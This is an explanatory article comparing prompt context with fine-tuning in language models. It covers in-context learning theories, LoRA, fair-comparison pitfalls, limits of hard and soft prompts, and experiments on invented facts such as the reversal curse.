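# Prompt context compared with fine-tuning: how examples, reasoning traces and personas shape language model behaviour

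## Prompting and fine-tuning, and what a fair comparison needs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Developers have two common ways to change these probabilities, and therefore the model's behaviour. They can put text in front of the question (prompting) or train the network further on that kind of text (fine-tuning).

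The probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The context, or prompt, is all the text the model receives before it starts its answer, including any system prompt (opening text that a developer writes for the whole conversation). The network uses the weights and context to compute activations, temporary values that pass from layer to layer until the last layer turns them into probabilities.

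Initially, a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x with probability p(y | x; θ). Adding a text c to the prompt changes this probability to p(y | c, x; θ) and leaves the weights the same. Fine-tuning on c changes it to p(y | x; θ′), with new weights θ′ and nothing added to the prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) compares the two in much the same notation.

Prompting and fine-tuning can both change what a single layer computes. Much of the layer's arithmetic consists of multiplying activations by a matrix of weights. Extra context changes the activations, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, while fine-tuning changes the matrix. Either change alters the product, but this does not mean that each method can produce every result the other can.

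### Examples, reasoning traces and personas

Much of the vocabulary for prompting comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. It calls a prompt zero-shot if it holds only an instruction, one-shot if it adds one example (an input with its answer), and few-shot if it adds several. Few-shot prompts in the paper usually had 10 to 100 examples, because no more fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Many-shot prompts, with hundreds or thousands of examples, became possible with longer windows. In-context learning is the change in behaviour that examples or facts in the context cause while the weights stay the same. Despite the word "learning", the term applies whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training, a question Brown and colleagues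 left open.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is a set of written intermediate steps that lead to an answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the original method as few-shot prompting in which each example contains a question, the steps and the answer, and notes that "Let's think step by step" on its own can also work. Either the developer or the model can write a trace. When the model writes it, the steps become part of the context for the final answer.

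A persona prompt describes who the model should answer as, such as a retired nurse from a small town. It usually contains no example answers, so its effect depends on what the model has already learned to associate with such a person. Without a persona prompt, a chat model answers in its default persona, the assistant character its developers trained it to play.

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token on a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable responses. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, used only base models because instruction tuning makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the method under test or from the earlier tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises a similar concern about studies that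 compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training on rewards instead of target texts), because these studies often start from instruction-tuned models. The drawback of using base models is that most people never interact with one.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning makes given target texts more probable. It does so by lowering a loss, the average negative log-probability of the target tokens:

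L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum runs over all T target tokens in the training data, and each token's probability depends on the question and the target tokens before it. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the same objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. Training software computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, given in *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the new weights are θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. The step overshoots if η is too large and barely changes the weights if η is too small. One pass through the training data is called an epoch.

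Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, introduced by Hu and colleagues, freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A layer then computes W₀x + BAx, where x represents the activations entering the layer. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. In GPT-3, a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 (four columns in B, four rows in A) hold about 98,000 in total. By using that rank and adapting only two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

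### Eight film reviews, both ways

Suppose a developer wants a base model to label film reviews as positive or negative and has eight labelled ones, four of each.

To prompt the model, the developer pastes in the eight reviews, each followed by its label, then the new review and the word "Label:". The model processes the whole string, and the developer compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a call without the eight reviews gives the same probabilities as before. A service may cache the examples' activations to avoid recomputing them, but the cache is separate from the weights.

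The prompt has to include the eight example reviews on every call. At 100 tokens each, they add 800 tokens per call, or 800 million tokens over a million new reviews. The developer also has to choose which examples to use, how to word the template and labels, and how to order the examples. Eight reviews can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and the order can affect the results. Because results vary with these choices, Mosbach and colleagues drew ten sets of examples for each setting and, on most of their tasks, tried three templates with each set.

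To fine-tune the model, the developer treats each review as a separate question and its label as the target. Suppose that before training the model gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If each label is one token, the loss is the average of −log of these probabilities, about 0.58, and the last review contributes more than a third of the total. That review also has the strongest effect on the weights, because the gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.8 for the last review and 0.1 for the first. If all eight reviews go into one batch, an epoch is a single step. After a few steps, the model gives the correct labels higher probabilities, and it may do the same for reviews it wasn't trained on.

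After fine-tuning, the new weights apply to every later input, even an unrelated one such as a request for a soup recipe, unless the developer goes back to the old weights or detaches the LoRA matrices. Training takes memory and computing time at the start, but each call then contains only the new review. The order of examples in a prompt no longer matters, but the developer still has to choose a template, and now also the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs.

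OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends starting with 50 examples, and the service requires at least 10, so this developer could not use it with only eight reviews. The guide's sample job runs for 10 epochs with one example per step, which would mean 80 steps on eight reviews. The service saves a copy of the model after each epoch in case later copies overfit, meaning that they memorise the training examples and do worse on new ones.

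Access to fine-tuning has narrowed for commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, as the one Anthropic offered for fine-tuning. Open-weight models can still be fine-tuned, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models* (2026) announces the addition of Google's Gemma 4 to a service that already covered Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Outside researchers can therefore use both prompting and fine-tuning on open models, but can only prompt many of the strongest commercial ones.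 Even where a company sells fine-tuning, its method may be unknown, which is why Mosbach and colleagues excluded GPT-3.

### What can spoil a comparison

In a matched comparison, the developer gives the same model the same data, once in the context and once as training data. The developer would then test both versions on new reviews from the same website (an in-distribution test) and perhaps on restaurant reviews (an out-of-distribution test, where the inputs differ in kind from the examples). Mosbach and colleagues, for instance, used sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, then tested on a collection designed to detect models that rely on shared words instead of meaning.

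Many published comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning also differed in the model or the amount of data used. Mosbach and colleagues point to work that compared GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has one five-hundredth as many weights. A gap between those two may be due to size alone. Other comparisons used more data for one method than for the other. This is easy to do by accident, because the context window limits how many examples fit in a prompt but not how many can be used for training. In the OPT models that Mosbach and colleagues used, 32 examples from one of their datasets overflowed the window. Comparing sixteen examples in a prompt with thousands in training is sensible for someone who wants the best available classifier, but it cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

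A fair comparison also depends on how long the model is fine-tuned. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, note that some studies favouring prompts had fine-tuned for one epoch, or for two to five. Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40, and Ghosh and colleagues for up to 50, keeping the best epoch. But longer training can also hurt generalisation. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights kept gaining in-distribution accuracy during fine-tuning, while their out-of-distribution accuracy peaked early and then fell. How well fine-tuning appears to generalise can therefore depend on when the researchers stopped. Choosing the stopping point using out-of-distribution scores also gives fine-tuning help that a prompt with a fixed set of examples does not get.

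The choice of learning rate can distort a comparison at least as easily. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer*, LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, but following that rule does not ensure a fair comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs per method and rates in that ratio. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, but both rates were four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2, so the apparent gap between the methods may be mostly due to poorly chosen rates. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 presented results under one fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for ten such methods, the best scores came within 1–2% of each other. Ghosh and colleagues did not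 search over learning rates either, so their fine-tuning results may understate what the method can do.

Test data may also have been in the pretraining text. Brown and colleagues searched for such overlap in 2020 and withheld or marked the GPT-3 results it might have inflated. MNLI, a dataset that Mosbach and colleagues had used, has been public since 2018. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that Qwen-2.5-7B, released in 2024, was pretrained on it, because that model did much better on MNLI than other models with both prompting and fine-tuning. The result suggests overlap but doesn't prove it, since Qwen may simply be a better model. If there was overlap, a few examples might mainly help the model recall answers already in its weights, and this recall would look like learning under either method.

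The same loss can mean different things for a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. Suppose that for a certain positive review the bare model gives "positive" a probability of 0.10 and "negative" 0.05, with the rest spread over words that are not labels. With eight examples in the prompt, these probabilities rise to 0.60 and 0.30. The loss on the correct answer drops from 2.3 to 0.5, but "positive" is still only twice as likely as "negative". The examples have taught the model the answer format and nothing about films. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that losses are not comparable between the two methods, because fine-tuning changes the weights and uses a bare input, while prompting keeps the old weights and uses a long prompt. They instead test whether each version gives correct strings a higher probability than slightly corrupted ones.

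Chlon and Huang take the opposite view. They measure prompting and fine-tuning from one baseline, the original model with an empty context, and count the bits each saves in predicting held-out answers. They split this saving into information stored about the answer, plus a correction of the model's prior expectations (which includes format), minus whatever the model fails to use. The two positions are closer than they look, because loss shows which version predicts the answers better but, without a breakdown of this sort, not which has learned more about the task. For labelled data, Mosbach and colleagues use a simpler remedy and compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels.

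Ghosh and colleagues say a fair comparison needs three things, which are a precisely specified task, equal resources and a comparable score. They admit that equal resources can only mean equal data here, because fine-tuning uses computing time during training, while prompting uses it every time the model runs.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Matched comparisons give the most direct answer, but only for the model, task and training recipe tested. Theory goes further in one respect, because a proof can show that some prompt, or some setting of the weights, produces a given behaviour. Such a proof does not show whether anyone would find that prompt or setting with eight reviews.

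Ablations remove or corrupt one part of the context, the training data or the network. If accuracy holds up after someone swaps the labels on half of the reviews, the correct labels contributed little to it, but researchers still don't know what did. Researchers can also measure activations to compare the changes that prompting and training make inside the network. Similar activations are weak evidence of a shared cause unless the researchers also alter them and find that the behaviour changes as a result. For personas, the natural check is to compare the model's answers with those of real people, since accuracy on a test is often irrelevant. Even then, a model can match a group's average answer but predict most members' answers incorrectly.

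Some studies combine prompting and fine-tuning, for example by training a model to give the same outputs without a prompt that it gives with one. If this works, it shows that the weights can reproduce the prompt's effect, but not that ordinary fine-tuning on the eight reviews would have produced the same weights.

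## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any single query, changing the weights can have exactly the same effect as a prompt.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Within a block, the context can therefore affect the current token only by changing the attention layer's output.

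### Replacing a context with a change to the weights

Let a be the attention output for the last token of a query on its own, and a′ the output when a context comes before the query. The feedforward network starts by multiplying this output by a matrix W. To get the same result without the context, we need a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′, or equivalently ΔW a = W(a′ − a).

Many matrices satisfy this equation. Dherin and colleagues take the one with the smallest entries, measured by the sum of their squares:

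ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a produces the factor aᵀa, which cancels ‖a‖² and leaves W(a′ − a). Every later step in the feedforward network therefore receives the same input as it would with the context. The formula works whenever a is not zero. ΔW is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1, which means its product with any vector lies along the same line.

For example, let W be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). Then a′ − a = (0, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1, so ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The new matrix W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as the context did. It leaves (0, 1) unchanged because ΔW has no effect on vectors perpendicular to a.

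Real blocks also have a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the block's final output. This lets the context affect the output without passing through W, so Dherin and colleagues also change the bias, a vector that the network adds at the end. They repeat the procedure for each block in a stack. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context matched those with the changed weights to about one part in a million.

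Llama and Gemma models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, show that in Llama a second rank-1 change, to the feedforward network's output matrix, has the same effect. In Gemma they change a trained vector that scales the output. Their proof also covers Mistral, Qwen and Falcon models. They tested the method by asking Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars by a slightly annoyed robot, then comparing its output with that of a copy that had changed weights and no context. With 32-bit numbers, both versions chose the same token at every step. With 16-bit numbers, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens because the formula divides by some very small values. A more stable formula restored agreement to 100%.

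### Why this does not make prompting a kind of fine-tuning

ΔW depends on the query, because both a and a′ do. Suppose that in the example above a second query has a = (0, 1), and the same context changes it to (1, 1). The first ΔW has no effect on (0, 1), so this query needs its own change, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding both changes to W gives a matrix of four ones, which works for both queries. But if a third query has a = (1, 1) and the context changes it to (1, 2), the combined matrix gives (2, 2), which is wrong. A matrix with thousands of columns can fit more queries exactly, but in general no fixed matrix will be exact for all of them.

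The update also changes from token to token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) derives a separate update for each position in the text, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute theirs for every token of the Mars forecast. If the developer fine-tunes the model, one change to the weights serves for all million film reviews, whereas replacing the prompt exactly would take a new set of changes for each review. It wouldn't save any work either, because the formula uses a′, which the developer can only get by running the model with the eight examples in the context.

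The equivalence also holds for any context, even one with no examples, and for any weights, even random ones, so it cannot show that a model has learned anything from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues write their updates as steps of gradient descent, one for each context token, but note that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. Their comparison with real fine-tuning is better evidence. They took a small transformer trained for linear regression and fine-tuned its feedforward weights on the same examples they had put in the context. The error fell in a similar way under both methods, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions.

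A fixed change to the weights can still approximate a prompt's effect well. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single update to as many as 100 queries for a one-layer regression model, and the updated model's accuracy on new queries approached that of the model with the context. Context distillation, covered in a later section, uses training to find such a change.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

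Older theories tried to explain what a model works out from the examples in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept". In short biographies, for instance, a name usually comes first, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer the concept from the text so far. If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model can infer the same concept and answer "Polish". In symbols:

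p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

More examples concentrate p(concept | prompt) on the right concept, which selects a task that the model could already do. Suppose the labels on the eight film reviews could give either the reviewer's verdict or the mood of the film's ending, and the model initially assigns the mood 99 times the probability of the verdict. If each example is three times as likely under the verdict reading, and we treat the examples as independent, eight of them multiply the odds of the verdict by 3⁸, or 6,561. The verdict is then about 66 times as likely as the mood.

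Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the model's predictions become the best possible for the task. The proof assumes that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random generators of text, and that the language model has learned this mixture perfectly. The task's concept must also occur in the mixture, and each example must provide enough evidence for the right concept to outweigh the confusion from joining unrelated examples. A prompt might go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for instance, which biographies don't normally do. On a small artificial dataset built this way, transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network) both learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

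According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later researchers dropped some of these assumptions. One analysis bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in a mixture of transformers and τ is the length of the context.

There is also evidence against the Bayesian account. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year which found that language models violate the martingale property. This property means that if the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner that samples further examples from its own predictions should not, on average, change those predictions after seeing them. The violation seems to count more against the general idea that models are Bayesian than against Xie and colleagues' theorem, which treats the prompt as one continuous document in which order can matter. Their own small models were also sensitive to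 the order of examples.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

A competing theory is that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples while it processes the prompt. For example, a model y = wx could start at w = 0 and learn from two examples of the rule y = 2x, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. The gradient of half the mean squared error is then −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5, so one step with a learning rate of 0.4 moves w to 2. For the new input 3, the model predicts 6.

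An attention layer can get this answer without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each example input, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each result by the matching example output and adds the products to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying this sum by 0.4/2 gives 6 again. This is linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1.

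Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights that make a linear attention layer do this calculation. They then trained small attention-only transformers on regression problems, which either behaved much like gradient descent or ended up with the same weights as the construction. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) published a similar but more complicated construction. Dai and colleagues (2023) went further and described in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning, but Dherin and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues' formal analysis also assumes linear attention.

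A transformer needs particular weights to run an algorithm, and training might not find them. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) examine this problem for linear regression in simplified transformers. They prove that the best weights implement a form of gradient descent.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that these results do not carry over to ordinary language models. The small transformers were trained only on sequences of examples from the same family of tasks as the test, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. The constructed weights also look unrealistic. In a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are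 much less sparse. Another of the constructed matrices depends on the number of examples in the prompt, but a trained model's weights stay the same however many examples the prompt contains.

Shen and colleagues also test the equivalence by changing the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but the order of examples in a prompt affects the answer. This rules out algorithms that ignore order, but not gradient descent on one example at a time, where order matters. They therefore ran several versions of gradient descent on LLaMA-7B, using ten orderings of eight news-classification examples, and found that order affected gradient descent and prompting to different degrees. Gradient descent and prompting also changed the model's output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, which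 seems right. Dherin and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning doesn't settle it, because they also used a transformer trained on regression.

### Tasks that text prompts cannot solve

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what any text prompt can achieve. A "hard" prompt consists of ordinary tokens, unlike the trainable vectors discussed below. The proofs concern a transformer with fixed weights, softmax attention and relative position encodings, but no layer normalisation and no limit on its context window. The task is a finite list of queries, each with a required answer, and one prompt must serve them all. The prompt solves the task with loss α if the average negative log-probability of the complete answers is at most α. It may be at most cLᵈ tokens long, where L is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants.

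This limit on prompts matters little if the designer knows the queries and the maximum length of the answers. Yu and colleagues show how to build a transformer that, with the right prompt, can give any set of answers to those queries, provided that no query is the beginning of another. Each set of answers has its own prompt, which works like a catalogue number.

This no longer holds if the answers can be of any length. Suppose a task has two different queries of equal length, x and z, and the answers are the same long text y followed by token A for x and by token B for z. The proof that no fixed transformer can handle every such task has two parts.

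First, there are only finitely many prompts of up to N tokens, and each can make only finitely many answers likely enough to meet the required loss. So there is some y of at least N tokens for which none of these prompts works. Second, any longer prompt leaves the query between two long stretches of text, the prompt before it and y after it. Attention scores in a fixed transformer are bounded, so the query's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the final predictions after x and after z become almost identical. Since A and B cannot both have a probability near 1 in the same distribution, the probability of A after x and the probability of B after z add up to less than 1.1 for a large enough N. The average loss is then above −ln 0.55, or about 0.6, so the transformer cannot meet any stricter target.

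This argument does not depend on the limit on prompt length, so even much longer prompts would not help. Different weights would help, because an earlier theorem used by Yu and colleagues guarantees that, for each of these tasks, some transformer can memorise it, though that transformer may not be the same size.

The theorem does not give the text length at which the problem appears. If attention scores stay between −5 and 5, one token among 1,000 can still receive up to 96% of the attention, while one among a million can receive only about 2%. Prompts of ordinary length may never get near the limit.

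### Finding the best prompt

A good prompt may be hard to find even when one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any prompt of the permitted length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. A proposed prompt can be checked quickly by running the model, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as that decision problem.

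The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a search for a prompt. Solving 3-SAT means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Yu and colleagues assign a token to each variable and treat the variable as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the prompt. They build a transformer that gives each token of the required answer a high probability only if the matching clause is satisfied. Apart from two special cases that are easy to check, a suitable prompt exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

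The proof uses transformers built only to encode logic puzzles, so the theorem does not show that searching for prompts is hard on a model trained on text. It also concerns the best possible prompt, whereas a developer usually wants one that is good enough. The theorem doesn't give fine-tuning a clear advantage, because finding the best possible weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case. Gradient descent is still useful despite that hardness.

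### Prompts much shorter or longer than the answer

Yu and colleagues also study prompts that grow more slowly than the answer, for example with the square root of its length. For any fixed transformer, such a prompt barely changes the average loss per token once the answer is long enough, because the prompt's influence fades as the answer gets longer. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers, so most long answers have no short prompt that produces them, though most possible answers are random strings that nobody would want.

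A short prompt can change an entire answer without contradicting the theorem about loss, because the loss scores each token with the correct earlier part of the answer already in the context. Suppose a system prompt asks for replies in French and the required answer is 1,000 French words. The prompt makes the first word much more likely, but after that the preceding French words are usually enough to show that the next word should be French, so the average loss hardly changes. Without the prompt, a model writing its own answer might have written it in English.

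Very long prompts have the opposite problem. When two queries have the same length and the same last token, a long enough prompt can't make the model answer them differently if the answers are longer than the queries. If the prompt makes the model give such an answer to one query, the model will give it to the other with almost the same probability. For N such queries with N different answers, the loss is at least about ln N, which is no better than giving each correct answer a probability of 1/N. Yu and colleagues conclude that text prompts have no scaling law, meaning that adding text doesn't keep improving results the way adding training data does. But the prompt length at which this starts depends on the transformer and the length of the answer, and the theorem gives no figure for real models. The theorem also doesn't cover the film reviews, because a one-word label is shorter than the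 review.

A prompt can avoid both problems if its length is proportional to the answer's, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for certain transformers and tasks. They advise developers to keep the two lengths in proportion, which goes further than their theorems justify.

They also ask when a prompt that works on a sample of queries will work on new ones. A guarantee that holds for every transformer and every kind of data requires the number of sample queries to grow roughly in line with the number of tokens in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 100-token prompt, their formula requires about 890,000 sample queries to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new queries is within 10 percentage points of the rate on the sample. This requirement is very cautious because the guarantee has to hold for every possible 100-token prompt, including any that fit the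 sample by luck.

### Prompts made of trainable vectors

A developer can also put trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the question instead of words. Prompt tuning adjusts these vectors by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Yu and colleagues' proof of incompleteness does not apply to soft prompts. There are infinitely many soft prompts of any given length, so the proof's counting step fails, and the vectors can be arbitrarily large, so the attention scores have no fixed limit.

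*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for inputs of a fixed length there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. As in Yu and colleagues' positive result, the transformer has the possible functions built in, and the prompt selects one. The theorem does not apply to a model already trained for another purpose.

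For a transformer with one layer, Wang and colleagues prove that no soft prompt, however long, can fit certain pairs of training examples. The two inputs end in the same token but require different outputs. Let u₁ and u₂ be the attention outputs at that token without a prompt, and t₁ and t₂ the attention outputs that would lead to the right answers. Adding a prompt replaces each u with a weighted average of that u and a vector p. The weights can differ between the inputs, but p is the same for both because the same token attends to the prompt. To turn u₁ into t₁, p has to lie on the line from u₁ through t₁, somewhere beyond t₁, and it has to do the same for u₂ and t₂. If u₁ = (0, 0), t₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and t₂ = (1, 1), the two lines are parallel and no p lies on both. A longer prompt gives more ways to produce p, but doesn't help here because both inputs still share the same p.

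Changing the feedforward weights avoids this problem, because u₁ and u₂ differ and the network can learn to treat them differently. Wang and colleagues tested this with vectors of ten numbers and three constructed datasets. Beyond a certain length, adding more prompt vectors did not reduce the error, while fine-tuning the feedforward layer or using LoRA at rank 2 brought it almost to zero. They also prove that memorising n examples in one layer can take at least n prompt vectors, though this applies only when n is smaller than the number of entries in each vector. The one-layer limits also apply to text prompts, which are a special case of soft prompts.

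For networks with many layers, such as language models, Wang and colleagues prove a limit only under strict conditions. If every attention and feedforward layer shrinks the differences between its inputs, the whole network never gives two different inputs the same output, so no soft prompt can teach it a task in which two inputs share an answer. Whether a network meets this condition depends partly on the size of the prompt vectors. When Wang and colleagues tuned soft prompts on LLaMA 7B, the vectors kept growing until the training loss levelled off, which makes the condition harder to satisfy.

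## Experiments with invented facts and invented languages

To measure what a model learns from a given text, researchers need content that was not in its pretraining data, since otherwise a right answer may come from pretraining. Several groups have therefore invented celebrities, animals with nonsense names, and languages made of digits. Because they made up the material, they also know exactly which facts they gave the model and which other facts follow from those.

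### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence facts about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and others put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). Each of these facts came in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that one order implies the other.

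When the question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. Descriptions scored lower partly because they are harder to reproduce word for word. When the question reversed the order, accuracy fell to 0.1% or less. In 12 training runs on GPT-3 models of four sizes, the correct name was never significantly more probable than a random one. Changing the learning rate and batch size, switching to a Llama model or expanding the dataset to 40,000 sentences didn't help.

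GPT-3 could reverse the same facts when they were in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put one fact in the prompt with three worked examples of reversal, and every model from 350 million to 175 billion parameters scored between 96.7% and 100%. The comparison with fine-tuning was not matched, because the prompt contained only the relevant fact and the training set contained 3,600 sentences.

They also found a gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since they didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

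The likely cause is that training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, while the loss does not depend on how probable A is after B. In a model that is only a table of scores, with a row for each entity just read and a column for each entity that could come next, training on "A is B" changes only row A, so A is no more likely after B than any other name.

A real network shares its weights between entities, so in principle the update could carry over to the reverse fact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that this does not happen in a simplified model that stores its facts in one matrix. Training on the forward facts fills one block of the matrix but leaves the block needed for the reverse facts at zero.

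One remedy is to train in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversals. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide parts of a text and make the model fill them in. These methods helped only if the model had to predict the entity that it would only have read in ordinary training. Even then, the network seemed to store the two directions separately rather than as one fact it could use either way.

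### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, turned this into a matched comparison. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its context, then asked the same questions. They used four main datasets:

- **Comparisons:** 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different openings. The test is whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
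- **Syllogisms:** 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model has to pick the right statement about troff and yomp from six.
- **Celebrities:** the 3,600 sentences from Berglund and colleagues. The model has to pick the right name for a description from four.
- **A hierarchy:** 2,200 short documents in the style of an encyclopedia, covering 110 categories of animals and objects. The facts come from the real world, but nonsense words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Dogs might become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony".

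Lampinen and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each answer option as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options. They counted the answer as correct if the right option had the highest probability. The model therefore could not write out any reasoning.

The gap was largest on the celebrities. With all the sentences in its context, Gemini identified people from their descriptions almost perfectly, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. In training, some celebrities' names had come after their descriptions, so the model had learned to produce those names and chose them whatever the question. The near-zero score therefore exaggerates the gap a little, though even 25% would have meant that the model had learned nothing about the reverse direction.

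The prompted model also outscored the fine-tuned model on the nonsense comparisons, but by a smaller margin. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, because the prompted model's score dropped significantly when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. On the syllogisms, the fine-tuned model scored above chance and the prompted model scored much higher. A fine-tuned model can get some syllogisms right by association, because "All X include Z" resembles "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z". Association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism.

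The hierarchy gave more mixed results. Lampinen and colleagues tested four kinds of statement:

- On rephrased facts that kept the original order, the prompt was somewhat better than fine-tuning.
- On reversals ("gruds are a type of abmes", so "abmes include gruds"), the prompt was much better, but fine-tuning also beat chance.
- On syllogisms (gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony), the prompt was again much better.
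- On category holdouts, where the only fact given about a category is what larger category it belongs to, both methods did poorly and the prompt hardly helped.

### Why fine-tuning sometimes manages a reversal

Fine-tuning probably beat chance on the hierarchy's reversals because other facts supported the same answer. For example, a model that learns "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with other winged things, and so with birds, without reversing the first statement.

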